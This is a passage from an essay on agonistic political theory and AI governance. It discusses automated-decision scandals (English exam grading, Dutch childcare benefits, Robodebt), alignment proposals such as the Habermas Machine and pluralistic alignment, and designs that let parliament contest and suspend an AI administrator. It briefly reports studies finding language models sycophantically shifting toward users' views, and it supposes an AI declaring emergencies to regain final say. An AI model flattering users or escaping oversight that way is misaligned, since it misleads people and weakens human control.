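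Opponents have so far fought Diella mainly by adversarial means. The Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who is accountable for any decisions the system makes, and Bisha went to an administrative court. The wider conflict between the Democrats and Rama's Socialists sometimes comes closer to antagonism, with disputed elections and petrol bombs, but Diella did not cause it.

### Three systems that did affect people's lives

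In 2020 the British government cancelled England's A-level exams, which largely determine university places, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict grades and rank their pupils in each subject. For larger classes, it ignored the predicted grades and fitted the ranking to a distribution based on the school's recent results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier attainment. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade could therefore have almost no chance of getting one. Ministers had asked for national results similar to those of previous years, and the model produced them.

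The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to select claims for inspection, and not being a Dutch citizen could raise a parent's risk score. But much of the cruelty came from officials and judges, who interpreted the law so harshly that a minor mistake, such as a missing signature, could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit.

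Australia's Robodebt scheme, the main example in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. It often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, and the scheme would calculate that he owed money.

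| Case | Scale | What people contested | Main channels | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades (2020) | About 280,000 results below teachers' predictions | The rule and its objective | Street protests, the press, members of parliament | Pupils got their teachers' grades if these were higher |
| Dutch childcare benefits (about 2005–2019) | About 26,000 parents by early estimates, with over 40,000 recognized as victims since | Individual decisions, then the repayment rule and the risk model | Appeals, journalists, a parliamentary inquiry | The cabinet resigned in 2021, and victims became entitled to at least €30,000 |
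| Robodebt (2015–2019) | About 433,000 people, with A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | Individual debts, then the averaging rule | Tribunals, an online campaign, court cases | The government ended income averaging and repaid or cancelled the debts |

The English pupils behaved as adversaries. Some chanted obscenities about the algorithm outside the education ministry, but they accepted the government's right to govern and wanted it to change its policy. They also won the argument over whether grades should stay in line with earlier years. Once ministers gave way, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although it had done roughly what his ministers wanted.

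In the Dutch and Australian cases, most of the hostility came from the state. Officials treated people who had made small mistakes, or none, as cheats. This falls short of antagonism in Mouffe's sense, since the victims kept their right to vote and organize, but it comes closer than anything the victims did. They mostly responded with appeals, interviews and lawsuits.

### Did democratic institutions keep the conflict adversarial?

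Victims in England could fight lawfully through courts, the press, parliament and elections, which may explain their restraint, since public pressure changed the policy four days after the results came out. This explanation fits the Netherlands and Australia less well, because the same institutions failed there for years. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. An Australian tribunal found some Robodebt debts unlawful in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only one person. Many legal rights to challenge automated decisions have the same weakness.

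Elections did not stop the schemes either. In 2019, Australians re-elected the government responsible for Robodebt. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later. If effective institutions were all that kept the victims from becoming hostile, many should have become hostile during those years, but there is little sign that they did.

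The victims may have stayed patient because they could see that the institutions might still work. Dutch parents had allies in parliament, including Pieter Omtzigt, who founded a party that won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and lost them all in 2025. Australia's Labor Party promised a Royal Commission into Robodebt and set one up after winning the 2022 election.

Another reason the victims didn't fight harder may be that they didn't know about one another. English pupils received their grades on the same morning and could compare them within minutes. Debt letters arrived one at a time, and many recipients thought they had made a mistake or felt ashamed. In Laclau and Mouffe's terms, nobody had yet linked the recipients' grievances into a chain of equivalence. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. People who suffer alone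 may never threaten the political order, and their quietness doesn't mean its institutions are working.

The institutions therefore explain how these conflicts ended better than why they stayed peaceful. All three cases happened in democracies where ministers could withdraw the system. None of these systems had the final say, and neither does Diella, so the cases cannot show what people would do if no human had the power to switch the system off.

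### How many people want AI to take political decisions?

Support for AI in government depends heavily on what the survey asks. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. In its 2021 survey, 51% favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the 2021 question also offered fewer politicians, which many would welcome for its own sake. It didn't propose giving an AI the final say, since the remaining parliamentarians could presumably outvote it.

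The university's 2024 survey found that 79% of Europeans supported using AI in public services such as traffic management, while 64% opposed using it to decide on parole. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 surveys, some people said they trust AI more than their representatives, but they did not say which decisions they would hand over to it.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this more directly in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), an experiment with 572 people in Germany. Participants read about the EU's budget being decided by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by the two together. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but thought politicians alone were more democratic. They tended to see the AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

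Voters have shown little interest in the few candidates who offered to let AI guide their decisions in office. Kayser-Bril reports that Andrew Gray, who promised to become a "superhuman" member of parliament with the help of software, won 99 of about 36,000 votes in northern England. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, as an AI candidate in 2024, won 327 of 11,500. Candidates without a major party usually do badly anyway, so these results are weak evidence of how voters would treat a similar proposal from a governing party. Rama's Socialists could provide a better test, but they won their last election four months before he made Diella a minister.

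## Can an AI trained on many people's values avoid the objection?

The automated systems in England, the Netherlands and Australia all served aims that officials had set. AI researchers have proposed several ways to take a system's aims from the public instead. This seems to answer the agonistic objection directly, because the farmers of the upper valley could hardly say that the administrator pursued other people's values if their own values had helped set its aims. The proposals differ mainly in how much agreement they assume among people.

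### What people would want if they knew more

The most optimistic proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. The AI would work out everyone's volition in this way and act where the results agreed.

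Yudkowsky attached many cautions. A person's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable, contradictory, or so remote from her present views that she couldn't understand them, and each of these should weaken their influence. Agreement is also more than a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something specific about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely. He also meant the method only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes might replace with a constitution, say, or with no AI at all. (He was already revising some of these rules when he published them.)

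Suppose the administrator extrapolates the farmers' wishes and predicts that, after years of study and of living among people from the coast, they would agree to give up the water. It then tells them that they themselves want their farms to close. This takes step 3 of the agonistic objection further, because the administrator that maximized income treated the farmers as mistaken about what was good for the region, while this one treats them as mistaken about what they want. If they protest, they give it more information about their present wishes, but those wishes don't settle the decision.

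Yudkowsky saw this danger in human politics. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition "when Fred himself protests", because people are bad at extrapolating volition and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He thought different precautions apply to an AI. A superintelligence might extrapolate better than a politician, but the farmers could not check whether it had.

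If the farmers' extrapolated wishes still conflicted with those of the greenhouse owners, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. This is a better safeguard than critics of the idea usually admit. But the method then gives no answer in the cases where people need politics, and waiting is not neutral, because the river keeps running while people decide. There may be many such cases. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* argued that the further people's wishes are extrapolated, the harder it becomes to make them cohere.

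### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that works with the opinions people actually hold. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
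2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best ones.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the members rank again.

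The researchers trained the system over successive rounds with new groups. They used people's responses to improve the first model's drafts and the second model's predictions, aiming to produce statements that members would endorse as strongly as possible.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one of them, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

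Tessler and his colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after a session with the machine. In groups of five, that is roughly equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. Scores did not change among people who only read one another's opinions.

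The treatment of minorities is the most interesting result for an agonist. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Using a measure of the text's position, the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But minorities lost support in the group on balance, growing in only 20 to 26% of discussions while the majority grew in 29 to 32%.

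Wichers objects that the designers treated agreement as success, and so settled "before anyone logged on" whether democracy should aim at consensus. She quotes the political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, who thinks the machine "overemphasises the desirability of agreement". She also quotes Sætra, who would give his magical decision box a very wide remit but warns that this system could become "a consensus machine". If people assume its statements are neutral, they may examine them less critically.

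Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation, and that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. According to Wichers, they cite Mouffe here. In the dispute over the river, for example, the winning statement might be that the group is divided about the future of the farms but wants the farmers compensated. This would be close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus, and Wichers dismisses it too quickly.

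However, the designers trained the machine to produce statements that people endorse, and people can endorse a vague statement as readily as a frank one. Everyone might endorse "a fair share of water for all", because "fair share" can work as an empty signifier, a term that each group reads in its own way. But that statement would not tell the engineer at the dam how far to open the gates.

The method also keeps opponents apart, because participants write to the machine in private. The researchers acknowledge that participants therefore lose the chance to build relationships. Living Valley's members found one another at meetings, and they might never have formed a party if each farmer had instead sent her opinion to a mediator and received a joint statement in return.

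### Representing disagreement

*Pluralistic alignment* aims to make an AI system reflect many people's values without reducing them to a single answer. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024, and *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) describes them.

An *Overton* model answers a contested question with a range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. If asked who should get the river's water, the model would set out the cases for the farms and the greenhouses. A *steerable* model adopts whatever values a user or an institution specifies, so it could answer as a member of Living Valley would. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 30% of residents favoured the farms, about 30% of the model's answers would too.

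Each form requires someone to make a political decision. For an Overton model, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and Mouffe's complaint about Rawls's use of "reasonable" applies again. For a steerable model, someone has to decide who is entitled to steer. For a distributional model, someone has to choose the population, and the farmers might be a majority in the upper valley but a small minority in the region. Ratto and colleagues add that existing inequalities shape people's beliefs, so a model that copies the distribution of opinion may also copy the exclusions behind it.

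A model can also represent every view on average without ever showing anyone an opposing one. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, blame a common training method that rewards answers people like and so teaches models to agree with whoever is asking. A farmer would hear that the valley's way of life matters most, and a greenhouse owner that prosperity does. Each would come away believing that the model agreed with her. Mouffe wants opponents to confront each other as adversaries, which these two would not have done.

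They propose that a model should do three things in a conversation about contested values:

- admit the limits of any view it expresses;
- point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's;
- change its position only for good reasons, and not because the user insists.

In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to shift towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they had good reasons for shifting. Both models are now out of date, and the researchers ask whose idea of a good reason their scoring reflects.

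These are sensible rules for an adviser, but the third would be a bad one for an administrator, because insistence is a legitimate part of politics. Voters can remove a minister without persuading her that she is wrong. A system that yields only to reasons could ignore any petition that contained no new argument.

### Proposals that give up convergence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that an AI serving many people can or should be guided by adding up their preferences. The main technical argument for adding them up comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His theorem assumes that the AI and every person satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. It implies that the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's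 satisfaction, the same kind of sum as the simple welfare function. The axioms require each person to be able to compare all her options on one scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, like Berlin, doubt that people can. They also think that any company or state able to build such a system would have reasons to favour its own interests, and that the likely result is a "tyranny of creator values".

They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms suited to its job, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms, which might sometimes give a group a veto. Authors, for example, might be able to stop an AI from copying their work even if most users wanted it to. People may find it easier to agree on a few rules than on how to rank every outcome.

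Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer three answers to the worry that people won't agree. A system could follow the norms that people would have agreed to, but this has the same problem as extrapolated wishes. Where one group's system hardly affects anyone else, each group can have its own. Otherwise people must keep negotiating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that this could end in conflict or exploitation, but they hope that people would at least agree on minimum safety standards. The river belongs to this last case, because the greenhouses can't use water that has already gone to a farm. A veto would protect the farmers, but the anglers would want one too, and somebody would have to decide who gets it.

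Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues come closest to Mouffe in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). Most of them also work at Google DeepMind, though they speak only for themselves. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their term for the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They ask "How can we live together?" rather than how to align AI with human values. Their image of society as a patchwork quilt comes from Rorty, although he hoped for a worldwide consensus around liberal institutions. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches that hold the patches together.

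In practice, they want communities to adapt AI systems to their own norms, and users, developers, platforms and regulators to share authority over what those systems may do. A reader replied that coherent extrapolated volition would act only where human values already agree, rather than impose agreement. A co-author answered that somebody from a particular culture still has to judge where values agree. People from another culture may not be able to tell the result from an imposition.

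Leibo and colleagues ask for less than Mouffe does. They want stability, and accept that it may come from coercion, self-interest, habit or respect for a fair procedure. Mouffe wants opponents to share a commitment to liberty and equality, and a society could be stable without one. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that the company providing the underlying model keep "fundamental safety guardrails" in place, and that communities adapt the model within them. That may be prudent, but it gives the company the power to decide which differences are tolerable.

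### Being represented and having power

The table compares the methods with the four conditions for adversarial politics.

| Method | Opponents may organize | Rival projects are on offer | The winner can be replaced | The winner admits a political choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Not required | Only where extrapolated wishes conflict | Only if extrapolated wishes favour it | No, it attributes the choice to the people |
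| Habermas Machine | Members write separately | Members rank versions of a joint statement | Not addressed | Only if the statement records the disagreement |
| Pluralistic alignment | Not required | Yes, as text | Not addressed | Yes, if it presents an answer as one of several |
| Negotiated norms | Yes, in order to negotiate | Yes | Yes, if people can renegotiate | Yes |
| Patchwork | Yes | Yes, between communities | Yes, where authority is shared | Yes |

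The last two methods answer the objection best because they leave power with people outside the AI. For the same reason, they don't justify giving an AI administrator final say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against having one system optimize for everybody, and Leibo and colleagues regard the unchecked concentration of power as the main danger. Someone who accepts either proposal has a reason not to create the administrator.

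The other methods can represent the farmers very well without giving them any power. A portrait and a lawyer both represent someone, but only the lawyer takes instructions from the person she represents. An administrator that could state Living Valley's case better than the group's own leaders would still be more like the portrait, because the group could not give it instructions.

A system that makes binding decisions also can't just describe both sides. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, point out that an AI with the power to determine an outcome always has a policy, since even doing nothing leads to a result. They tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas where the only options were to act or to decline. In one, a model detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. Merely rewording a dilemma changed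 how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. Three artificial dilemmas are a narrow test, but the results suggest that how well a model presents several values doesn't predict which one it will follow when it has to act.

The administrator could avoid picking a side by applying distributional pluralism and dividing the disputed water in proportion to public support. If 30% of residents favoured the farms, the farmers would get back 9 million of the 30 million cubic metres they lost. They would then have some real power, because every resident they persuaded would bring them more water. This is probably the best use an AI government could make of pluralistic alignment.

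Dividing the water is still a choice. Residents of the coast may say that a 70% majority should win outright, and the farmers may say that 9 million cubic metres is too little to keep the valley going. Many decisions, such as whether to build a dam, can't be divided. The farmers also have a means of winning only as long as the administrator must keep asking the public and obey the answer. But under that requirement, residents are in effect voting on the water, and the administrator no longer has the final say.

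### The builders' reply

The people who build these tools can answer that they never meant them to govern. *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024), an article reposted on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes Michael Henry Tessler saying his system was "not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". The paper recommends using it only within a larger deliberative process, with carefully chosen participants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think a good AI assistant helps people make hard choices without claiming to know which option is best.

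This reply answers the agonistic objection, which barely applies to advisers. The Habermas Machine may even help adversaries by showing them what their opponents would accept. It would be unfair to blame its designers for what might happen if somebody let it make the final decision.

An adviser can still affect who wins. Tessler and his colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The share of participants who agreed that the country should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% before the sessions to 51% afterwards, so a vote held after the sessions could have had a different result from one held before. Views on Brexit did not change.

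The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, and a discussion led by people might have changed as many minds. But the participants did not choose what to discuss. A language model wrote the candidate questions, and the researchers removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Mouffe would want to know which conflicts disappeared at that stage. If people wrote the questions themselves, they could use the same machine and still choose what to discuss.

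## Can automated government be designed so that people can contest it?

Choosing what to discuss gives people some control over a machine that only advises them. A machine that makes decisions needs stronger controls, which designers, computer scientists and lawyers have tried to provide through *contestability*. A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge the decision, the rule behind it or the objective behind the rule, and get it changed. Many who work on contestability take ideas from Mouffe, but most of their proposals give people less power than a political opposition has.

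### Designs that provoke a dispute

In *Adversarial Design*, DiSalvo (2012) describes objects and services that express or enable agonism. He contrasts them with "design for politics", which improves the mechanisms of government, for example by making a ballot paper clearer. Adversarial designs make people question an arrangement they had taken for granted.

Designers can reveal hegemony, as Josh On did with They Rule, a website where visitors map the directors that large American companies share. The names were already public, but the map makes it obvious that a few people sit on many boards.

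Designers can also "reconfigure the remainder", a term DiSalvo takes from Honig for whatever an order leaves out. Kelly Dobson rebuilt a 1950s blender so that it runs only when somebody growls at it, and speeds up as the pitch rises. People who use it may notice how firmly other designers have decided that machines should obey quietly.

Finally, designers can articulate collectives, in roughly Laclau and Mouffe's sense of linking separate elements. In DiSalvo's opening example, Natalie Jeremijenko and her collaborators fitted about half a dozen toy robot dogs with wheels and pollution sensors, then released them in 2002 on the site of a former glass factory in the Bronx. The dogs were crude instruments, but each release was a media event that brought young people, hobbyists and reporters together over what might be in the soil.

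Living Valley could use all three. It could map who owns the greenhouses, film what the administrator's measures leave out, and put its own sensors in the river. These projects would help the farmers start a dispute but would give them no power to settle it.

In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) doubts that the algorithms that rank books, news and search results are agonistic by themselves, because they choose among competing items out of sight and display a winner. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users voted up a theory that one of the suspects was Sunil Tripathi, a missing student who was not involved. Many users disputed the theory at the time, but anyone who looked only at the ranking would have seen agreement. Crawford suggests that websites copy Wikipedia's public edit histories and "talk" pages, so that the argument over an item stays visible even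 after somebody deletes the item. This would make reactivation easier, because people would not have to search for a record of the original dispute.

Crawford also wants researchers to look beyond the algorithm to the people who design it, argue over it and try to trick it. In 2009 members of the online forum 4chan rigged *Time* magazine's poll of influential people so that the forum's founder won and the first letters of the top 21 names spelled out a joke. They contested the poll as opponents *Time* had failed to keep out, without a legitimate place in the contest.

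### Rival models of the same person

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, responds to Crawford that engineers can design algorithms in agonistic ways, even if a machine's decisions may never be agonistic. She builds on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's account of machine learning, in which a program learns when its performance at a task *T*, measured by a metric *P*, improves with experience *E*. People have to choose all three. Mitchell also showed that a program without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it hasn't seen. Nobody can therefore build a model free of bias in this sense, and people can only ask which assumptions a model makes and who chose them.

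Hildebrandt's *agonistic machine learning* would require companies and governments that use machine learning to explore and enable other ways of representing the same person as data, so that no single description of that person could pass as the true one. For example, if a public bank used a model to predict which farms would survive and lent to those farms, the farmers could build a rival model.

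| | The bank's model | The farmers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Task (*T*) | Predict whether the farm will be profitable in five years | Predict whether anyone will still farm the land in five years |
| Experience (*E*) | Bank records | Bank records, farm visits and family histories |
| Metric (*P*) | Both kinds of mistake count equally | Refusing a farm that would have survived counts three times as much as lending to one that fails |

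The metric alone can reverse a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a farm survives, *a* the cost of refusing a farm that would have survived, and *b* the cost of lending to one that fails. Refusing then has an expected cost of *pa*, and lending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b*. Lending is better when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the bank should lend only if *p* is above 0.5. If *a* is three times *b*, it should lend whenever *p* is above 0.25. So if both models gave a farmer a 30% chance, she would get the loan under one metric but not the other, and a more accurate prediction that was still 30% wouldn't change that.

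Other disputes have a right answer. Hildebrandt describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had routinely admitted such patients, and treatment had probably kept their death rate down. Doctors saw the mistake immediately. Everyone had a reason to want it corrected, whereas the bank and the farmers want different things.

Hildebrandt hopes that agonistic learning will lead to "robust outcomes", and she recommends that developers of important systems register their designs in advance and report results on several metrics. This makes her closer to a scientist testing rival hypotheses than to Mouffe, who doesn't expect adversaries to converge. Having rival models also doesn't settle which one the bank should use, so somebody needs the authority to choose. Hildebrandt insists, too, that explaining how a system reached a decision doesn't justify it.

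### An experiment with disagreement

In early 2024, Google's Gemini was criticised for generating pictures of Nazi soldiers as people of colour. Its developers had tried to correct a lack of diversity by changing users' results without involving them. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, tested whether an interface that openly presents disagreement would work better.

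They recruited 29 students at one American university, who each made a collage of ten images of a subject such as "World War II" or "a Korean person". Everyone started with a plain image generator and then tried to improve the collage with three other interfaces, in varying orders:

- one rewrote the request to add diversity, as Gemini had reportedly done;
- one suggested more detailed and attractive versions of the request;
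- the "agonistic" one searched Wikipedia for controversies about the subject and offered interpretations that challenged common assumptions, each with a source and a reason. Users had to wait three seconds before they could accept one.

Students reported the most rethinking with the agonistic interface. Of the images they added from it, 67% were of a kind they already had in mind, compared with 90% to 98% for the other three interfaces. It was also the only interface that led anyone to realize their original idea was wrong or to change it substantially, though this happened with only 4% of images. One student asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, expecting white men around a table. After Haiti's declaration came up in the interface, the student realized that many countries have one.

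Students gave diversity as a reason for 45% of the images they added with the agonistic interface, but only 24% with the interface that inserted diversity automatically. They often found the automatic version inaccurate or fake. This suggests that people more readily accept a challenge to their views when they can see its source and can refuse it.

The sample was small, and the novelty of the interface may have helped. More importantly, the students never faced an opponent. A language model had selected the disagreements, and a student who disliked an interpretation could ignore it without consequence. One student rejected an image of a Sudanese Arab because it felt unfamiliar. Each student could also keep a separate collage, whereas the farmers and the greenhouse owners have to share one river.

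### From a single decision to the mandate

Kars Alfrink's work on *contestable AI* deals more directly with public decisions. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes his aim as building systems that stay open and responsive to dispute throughout their life. His guiding metaphor is the "agonistic arena", which draws on Mouffe and on ancient Greek ideals of democratic competition. An arena lets opponents confront each other in public, which submitting an appeal form to an office does not.

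For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues made a video of an imaginary contestable version of the camera cars that cities use to scan streets, and discussed it with 17 civil servants. The interviews raised doubts about whom the participating citizens would represent and whether cities had the capacity to respond. Alfrink and colleagues note that most research on contestability covers individual appeals or participation early in a system's development.

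The systems themselves are another obstacle. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most current AI is static, but a contestable system must be able to revise how it makes decisions when a challenge succeeds. Otherwise a successful appeal corrects one decision and the system goes on making others like it.

An objector can aim at four different things.

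| Level | What the farmers might say | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision | "You misread my water meter." | A reviewer |
| The rule | "The compensation formula ignores tenants." | The agency, a court or parliament |
| The objective | "Income shouldn't come first." | Parliament or the voters |
| The mandate | "An AI shouldn't allocate water at all." | Parliament, the voters or a constitutional court |

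The higher levels aren't always more urgent. Someone with an incorrect debt needs it corrected quickly more than they need a debate about the purpose of welfare. But success at one level doesn't bring success at the next, and the agonistic objection is mainly about the objective and the mandate.

European law mostly addresses individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A government would normally rely on the third. According to guidelines from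 European regulators that Hildebrandt cites, officials can't avoid Article 22 by routinely approving whatever the system produces.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Formally, the article still appears to apply from its original date, 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Because Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, people probably can't rely on it much before then.

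Neither right would help the farmers much, because both protect individuals against decisions about them, and moving 30 million cubic metres of water is a policy. People can sometimes contest a system's mandate in court. In 2020 campaigners got a Dutch court to stop SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. But they had to show a violation of a human right, and a region doesn't violate anyone's human rights merely by preferring income to farms.

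It also matters why people should be able to contest a system. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics, found that some respondents valued contestability for its own sake and others as a means to ends such as fairness and accountability. If contestability were only a means, a sufficiently fair and accurate administrator could do without it. Mouffe would have to side with those who value it for its own sake.

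### An arrangement that reaches the top

A region could reach all four levels by combining institutions that mostly exist already. Before an election, each party would publish the objective it wanted the AI to pursue, including the measures, the weights and any limits that no gain could override. The winning majority would enact its objective as law, and the AI could not refuse it. The public vote would make it hard for anyone to claim afterwards that the objective was simply the rational one.

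Both the objective and the law authorizing the AI would expire a year after the next election. Parliament would then have to decide each time whether to automate the work and, if so, what the AI should aim for. Expiry is better for opponents than a right of repeal, because the objective's supporters have to win another vote to keep it. But if the old objective continued whenever parliament couldn't agree on a new one, its supporters could keep it by stalling. Parliament should therefore choose a simple fallback in advance, such as dividing the water according to the average of the past ten years, although even that would favour somebody.

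The opposition would get money for its own engineers, access to the government's data under the same confidentiality rules, and the right to run the AI with different weights. It would also need its own models. The CPB, a Dutch government institute, has calculated the effects of party manifestos before elections since 1986. Voters can compare the results, but critics complain that parties write policies to score well in the institute's model.

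Finally, a majority of parliament could suspend the AI at any time, and a third of its members could delay an irreversible measure for 60 days. Officials would have to practise managing the river without the AI, or nobody would dare to use these powers.

### Changing a weight

Suppose the water that went to the coast had supplied 600 farms, at 50,000 cubic metres each. A cubic metre earns €1.20 more in the greenhouses, so keeping one farm costs the region €60,000 a year. The governing party's objective counts only income. Living Valley proposes

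*S* = *Y* + *vF*,

where *Y* is the region's income, *F* is the number of farms still working, and *v* is the value the region places on keeping a farm, in euros a year. The water goes back if *v* is above €60,000.

Living Valley campaigns to set *v* at €55,000. Its engineers have built a model that includes the cost of fires on abandoned land, which the government's model left out. They estimate this cost at €10,000 a year for each closed farm, which lowers their figure for the cost of keeping a farm from €60,000 to €50,000. With *v* at €55,000, the farmers get their water back under the opposition's model but not under the government's.

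The two sides now disagree about a fact, the cost of fires, and a value, the worth of a farm. Auditors can check the fire records, and voters decide on *v*. If the opposition had been able to change only the weights in the government's model, it would have lost because of a cost nobody had measured.

Suppose the auditors confirm the estimate and Living Valley's alliance wins the election. Parliament sets *v* at €55,000, and the AI publishes a new allocation showing who will gain and lose. The greenhouse owners have borrowed money to expand, so their allies use the 60-day delay, and parliament agrees to return the water over three years. The greenhouse owners have still lost, but they now have the opposition's engineers and data, and they know when the law expires.

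The AI in this arrangement is a delegated decision-maker, so the arrangement answers the agonistic objection by removing the AI's final say.

### Would this only manage dissent?

A critic could say that the arrangement tames the opposition. The state pays the opposition's engineers and sets the timetable, and anyone who wants change has to express it as a measure, a weight or a limit. Politics might become a contest between two teams of modellers, with everyone else only watching.

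But parliaments also manage dissent, and Mouffe doesn't want to abolish them. The people in power must be able to lose something they care about, as the governing party can lose the river here. An administrator who held staged votes to make people feel included would risk nothing.

The worry about experts is harder to answer. A party could campaign in plain language for "keep the farms" and let its engineers work out the weight, much as ministers leave lawyers to draft bills, but voters would have to trust those engineers. DiSalvo's contrast also suggests that official channels can't be enough, because they are design for politics, and adversarial design often begins where nobody has provided a channel. Jeremijenko, for example, could release her dogs without a seat on a committee. Farmers must therefore remain free to strike, march and take their own measurements without going through the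 approved procedure first.

### Speed and safety

Contesting a decision takes time. If the farmers had been able to delay the original transfer of water by 60 days, the region would have lost about €5.9 million in income. During a flood, an operator may have only hours to open a dam's gates. But decisions at different levels can be made at different speeds. Parliament can debate in the dry season which land to flood first, the AI can act on that decision when the river rises, and people can contest the result afterwards.

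Safety is a more serious problem, because a complex system may behave unexpectedly when its objective changes. Engineers would have to test each change in simulation and then on a small part of the river. Access to models also helps people who want to cheat, and Crawford gives this as one reason companies keep their algorithms secret. Confidentiality rules would reduce this risk, but they would limit what the opposition could tell voters.

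Contest can also make a system safer, as it did when doctors rejected the pneumonia model.

Someone still has to decide when a case is too urgent to contest. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and an AI that could declare emergencies itself might regain the final say that parliament had taken away. Parliament could instead list the emergencies in which the AI may act before people can contest its decision, and make those powers lapse after a few days unless elected members renew them.

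## Would material abundance end political antagonism?

People need ways to contest an AI's objective only if they still have something to fight about. If advanced AI could give the farmers and the greenhouse owners all the water they wanted, they might have no reason left to fight. Philosophers and economists made versions of this argument long before computers existed.

### The case for abundance

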